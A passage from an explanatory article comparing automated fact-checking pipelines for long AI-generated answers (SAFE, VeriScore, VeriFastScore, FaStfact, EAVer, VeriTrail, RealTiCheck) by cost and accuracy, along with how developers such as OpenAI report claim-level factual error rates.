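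Preparing the sub-claims also costs money. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced the VeriScore pipeline, estimates that SAFE's instructions for making sub-claims self-contained and testing their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 sub-claims, not counting the text being checked.

Wang and colleagues, who built ElementCheck, ran several systems with GPT-4o-mini on the same long answers, which averaged 465 words. The table gives averages per answer.

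| System | Units checked | Model calls | Searches | Tokens read and written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 125.0 | 94.0 | 58,900 |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 30,800 |
| ElementCheck (checks sentences) | 17.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 25,400 |
| FaStfact | 17.3 | 22.7 | 4.7 (page downloads) | 22,800 |

SAFE is expensive mainly because it extracts over five times as many sub-claims as FaStfact. The simplest way to cut the cost is therefore to extract fewer sub-claims. In the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, the method that split claims most finely was also among the least accurate.

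A small verifier makes each check cheaper. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and came close to GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. At that ratio, 205 checks by the small model cost about half as much as one by GPT-4. Large models have become cheaper since 2024, so the saving is probably smaller now. MiniCheck also needs documents to check against, so it doesn't reduce the cost of searching for them.

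### Checking every part in one pass

Much of the expense comes from handling each sub-claim in its own model call, but sub-claims can also be checked together. For *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list an answer's claims and label them all in a single pass.

A typical answer in the VeriFastScore paper has 14 sentences and 23 checkable claims. VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to verify them, for a total of 60 operations. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, joins the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence, and gives that evidence to the model with the answer.

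This cut the average search time from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds and the time for everything else from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds. The total fell from about 104 seconds to 23, so the new system is 4.5 times as fast. Rajendhran and colleagues report a speedup of 6.6, perhaps because they averaged the speedups on individual answers. Running VeriScore's calls in parallel, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did for training, also shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

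VeriFastScore, the faster system, often disagrees with the original VeriScore about individual claims. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 18% the opposite one, and it missed 15%. Many of these differences cancel out in the scores. The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 when averaged for each of 12 language models. VeriFastScore is therefore a reasonable substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but a much weaker one when looking for the false claim in an answer.

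VeriFastScore is not always wrong when its output differs from VeriScore's, because VeriScore also makes many mistakes. One answer included a warning that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore changed this to "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and rejected it. VeriFastScore kept the original meaning and accepted the claim.

### Skipping the search when the model is confident

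*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs fewer searches. A language model extracts the claims from several sentences at once and labels each one without looking anything up. The labels are either definite, such as "supported", or hedged, such as "likely supported". The system skips the search only if the label is definite and the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For the remaining claims, it downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, and picks out the most relevant passages, whereas VeriScore relies on search snippets of about 24 words.

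In the FaStfact paper's tests, FaStfact used 5,615 tokens per answer, 75% fewer than VeriScore's 22,848. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues above, the reduction was only 26%. The two teams used different models and may have counted tokens differently, but Wang and colleagues didn't design either system.

Wan and colleagues also compared the systems with human annotations, using a score that combines factual precision with whether the answer has the expected number of supported claims. The average score was 0.792 from human labels, 0.780 from FaStfact and 0.899 from VeriScore. FaStfact's average was close partly by luck, because it scored biographies too high (0.677 against 0.522 from human labels) and open-ended answers and essays too low (0.774 against 0.889), and these errors canceled out. The annotators also seem to have started from FaStfact's own list of claims, which would favor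 it. FaStfact was less accurate than VeriScore in Wang and colleagues' direct comparison.

A confident model can be wrong, and if it skips the search, nothing will correct the error. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to group claims about the same subject and to search only if it rated at least one claim in the group as uncertain. Its verdicts were wrong for 15% of the claims it had marked as high confidence, 33% of those marked medium and 20% of those marked low. Searching more did not improve the results, however. Removing the confidence rule raised the number of searches from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, and macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.741 to 0.722.

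They also compared EAVer with older pipelines and with large models that listed and labeled all the claims in one call, without searching. The scores below are for human-annotated answers. The search counts are averages over these answers and a second test set.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.621 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 0.693 | 48.1% |
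| Min and colleagues' method | 35.9 | 0.646 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 0.609 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.650 | 36.3% |
| GPT-4.1, one call | 0 | 0.707 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call | 0 | 0.722 | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 0.741 | 35.9% |

The first four pipelines used GPT-4.1, yet a single GPT-4.1 call had a higher macro-F1 than any of them. The single call also accepted more unsupported claims than three of the four pipelines, so the searches did make the checker more likely to reject claims. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues scored only the claims that closely matched the annotators' wording. Far fewer claims from FIRE and from Min and colleagues' method matched, so each system's score covers a somewhat different set of claims.

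None of these figures is for a check that gives the whole text a single label, since even the one-call models listed the claims and labeled each one. A reader who wants verdicts on the parts can now get them for roughly the price of one long call. Giving every part its own search and verifier call costs more, and on this test the extra expense mostly wasn't worth it.

### How AI developers report factual errors

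OpenAI checks its models' answers claim by claim and publishes two kinds of error rate. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model with web access extracted the claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use and marked major and minor errors. The first rate is the share of claims with any error, which is close to one minus factual precision. The second is the share of answers with at least one major error, a version of the all-must-hold rule that allows minor errors.

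The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The GPT-5 model that reasons before answering had a 65% lower rate of false claims than the older o3, and 78% fewer answers with a major error. The faster GPT-5 model reduced these by 26% and 44% compared with GPT-4o.

The news site Aigazine gives absolute rates from OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
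|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, but the rankings could differ if the models wrote different numbers of claims per answer. Suppose a model with GPT-5.2's claim error rate of 0.8% wrote 20 claims per answer, while a model with GPT-5.1's rate of 1.5% wrote only six. If errors were independent, about 15% of the first model's answers would contain an error (1 − 0.992²⁰), compared with 9% of the second's (1 − 0.985⁶). Someone who acts on a whole answer probably cares more about the share of answers with errors, though that measure favors models that write less. The order can also change if one model's errors cluster in a few answers, or if more of them are major.

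The grader is a weak point. When people judged the claims that OpenAI's grader had extracted for the GPT-5 system card, they agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. A 25% disagreement rate is high for a measure used to report error rates of around 1%, unless the checked sample had many more doubtful claims than usual. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. This is reassuring, but it is the company's own judgment.

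OpenAI kept the cost down on two public sets of prompts, including the biography prompts from Min and colleagues, by checking claims in batches. One call to o3 listed the relevant claims in an answer, and further calls checked them ten at a time using web search. An answer with 30 claims therefore takes four calls instead of 31. For these prompts, the card reports only the share of false claims.

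This shows that a large developer finds part-by-part grading practical and useful enough to publish. The card doesn't compare the method with grading answers whole, so it isn't evidence that part-by-part grading measures errors better. Readers also can't safely compare error rates from different cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores on its safety tests generally aren't comparable with those in earlier cards because the graders and test sets change, and factuality tests have the same problem.

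Some of Anthropic's published tests use short answers, which leave little to split into sub-claims. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model got 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. It also got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark from Google. Scores on such short answers are weak evidence of how many errors the same model would make in a page of text.

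### Tracing an error through several steps

Part-by-part checking can also help developers find where an error entered a system. To summarize a book, for example, a system may summarize short passages, then summarize those summaries, and so on. A false statement in the final text could have come from any step. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method, built at Microsoft Research, that works backward through these steps.

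VeriTrail first uses Claimify to extract claims from the final text. For each claim, a language model selects sentences that support or contradict it from the inputs to the last step. The model then gives a verdict, and the process repeats one step further back until it reaches the source or the model has rejected the claim a set number of times in a row. If a late summary supports the claim but the texts it was written from do not, the system probably introduced the error when it wrote that summary.

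VeriTrail also splits each claim further, but it doesn't give the smaller parts separate verdicts. For example, the claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare has two parts, the acquisitions and the reason for them. These parts guide the search for evidence. The model then judges the whole claim, so it can still consider how the parts are linked, much as in TriQua.

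Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. VeriTrail and the retrieval baseline, which gave the model the 15 most similar passages, both used GPT-4o. The two long-context models received the whole book for each book claim, and all the articles, or as many as would fit, for each news claim.

| Method | Books: macro-F1 | Books: balanced accuracy | News: macro-F1 | News: balanced accuracy |
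|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one rejection | 0.740 | 84.6% | 0.766 | 83.0% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three rejections | 0.845 | 83.6% | 0.795 | 76.3% |
| Retrieval | 0.696 | 76.5% | 0.751 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, long context | 0.611 | 60.8% | 0.498 | 57.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, long context | 0.607 | 58.2% | 0.629 | 61.5% |

On the books, waiting for more rejections before stopping reduced false alarms but missed more unsupported claims. Stopping after one rejection caught 87% of the unsupported claims, but fewer than half of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Stopping after three caught 71%, and about three quarters of the claims it flagged were unsupported. A developer looking for bugs might accept the extra false alarms, but a reader probably wouldn't.

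Every method judged the same extracted claims, so the results measure the benefit of tracing evidence back step by step, not of splitting the text. VeriTrail's lead over retrieval is the most informative comparison because both used the same model. That lead was clear on the books but modest on the news. VeriTrail's main selling point is finding the step where an error arose, but the table doesn't show how often it finds the right one, because people labeled only whether the sources supported the final claims.

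### Claims less than a day old

Fact-checkers often have to judge a claim before much evidence exists. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) tested a system called RealTiCheck on claims less than 24 hours old. It compared the system's verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 of these claims over six days.

RealTiCheck searches the web and combines verdicts on separate pieces of evidence, not on sub-claims. It accepts a claim when the share of evidence supporting it reaches a set threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the claims it accepted. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance between accepting too many claims and too few, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, F1 reached 0.87. These scores are for supported claims,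 so they don't directly measure how well the system catches false ones.

Evidence quality made a large difference. On older benchmark claims, keeping only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, and also restricting the search to mainstream news brought the improvement to 19.1%. Arya and colleagues were surprised that a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a tuned threshold.

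RealTiCheck, which does not give sub-claim verdicts, is good evidence that automatic checking can be useful within hours of a claim's appearance. Splitting new claims into parts might still help, because a checker could confirm the parts about older events and leave the new part undecided. This needs a separate test, ideally one in which the same fact-checkers see verdicts on whole claims and on their parts.
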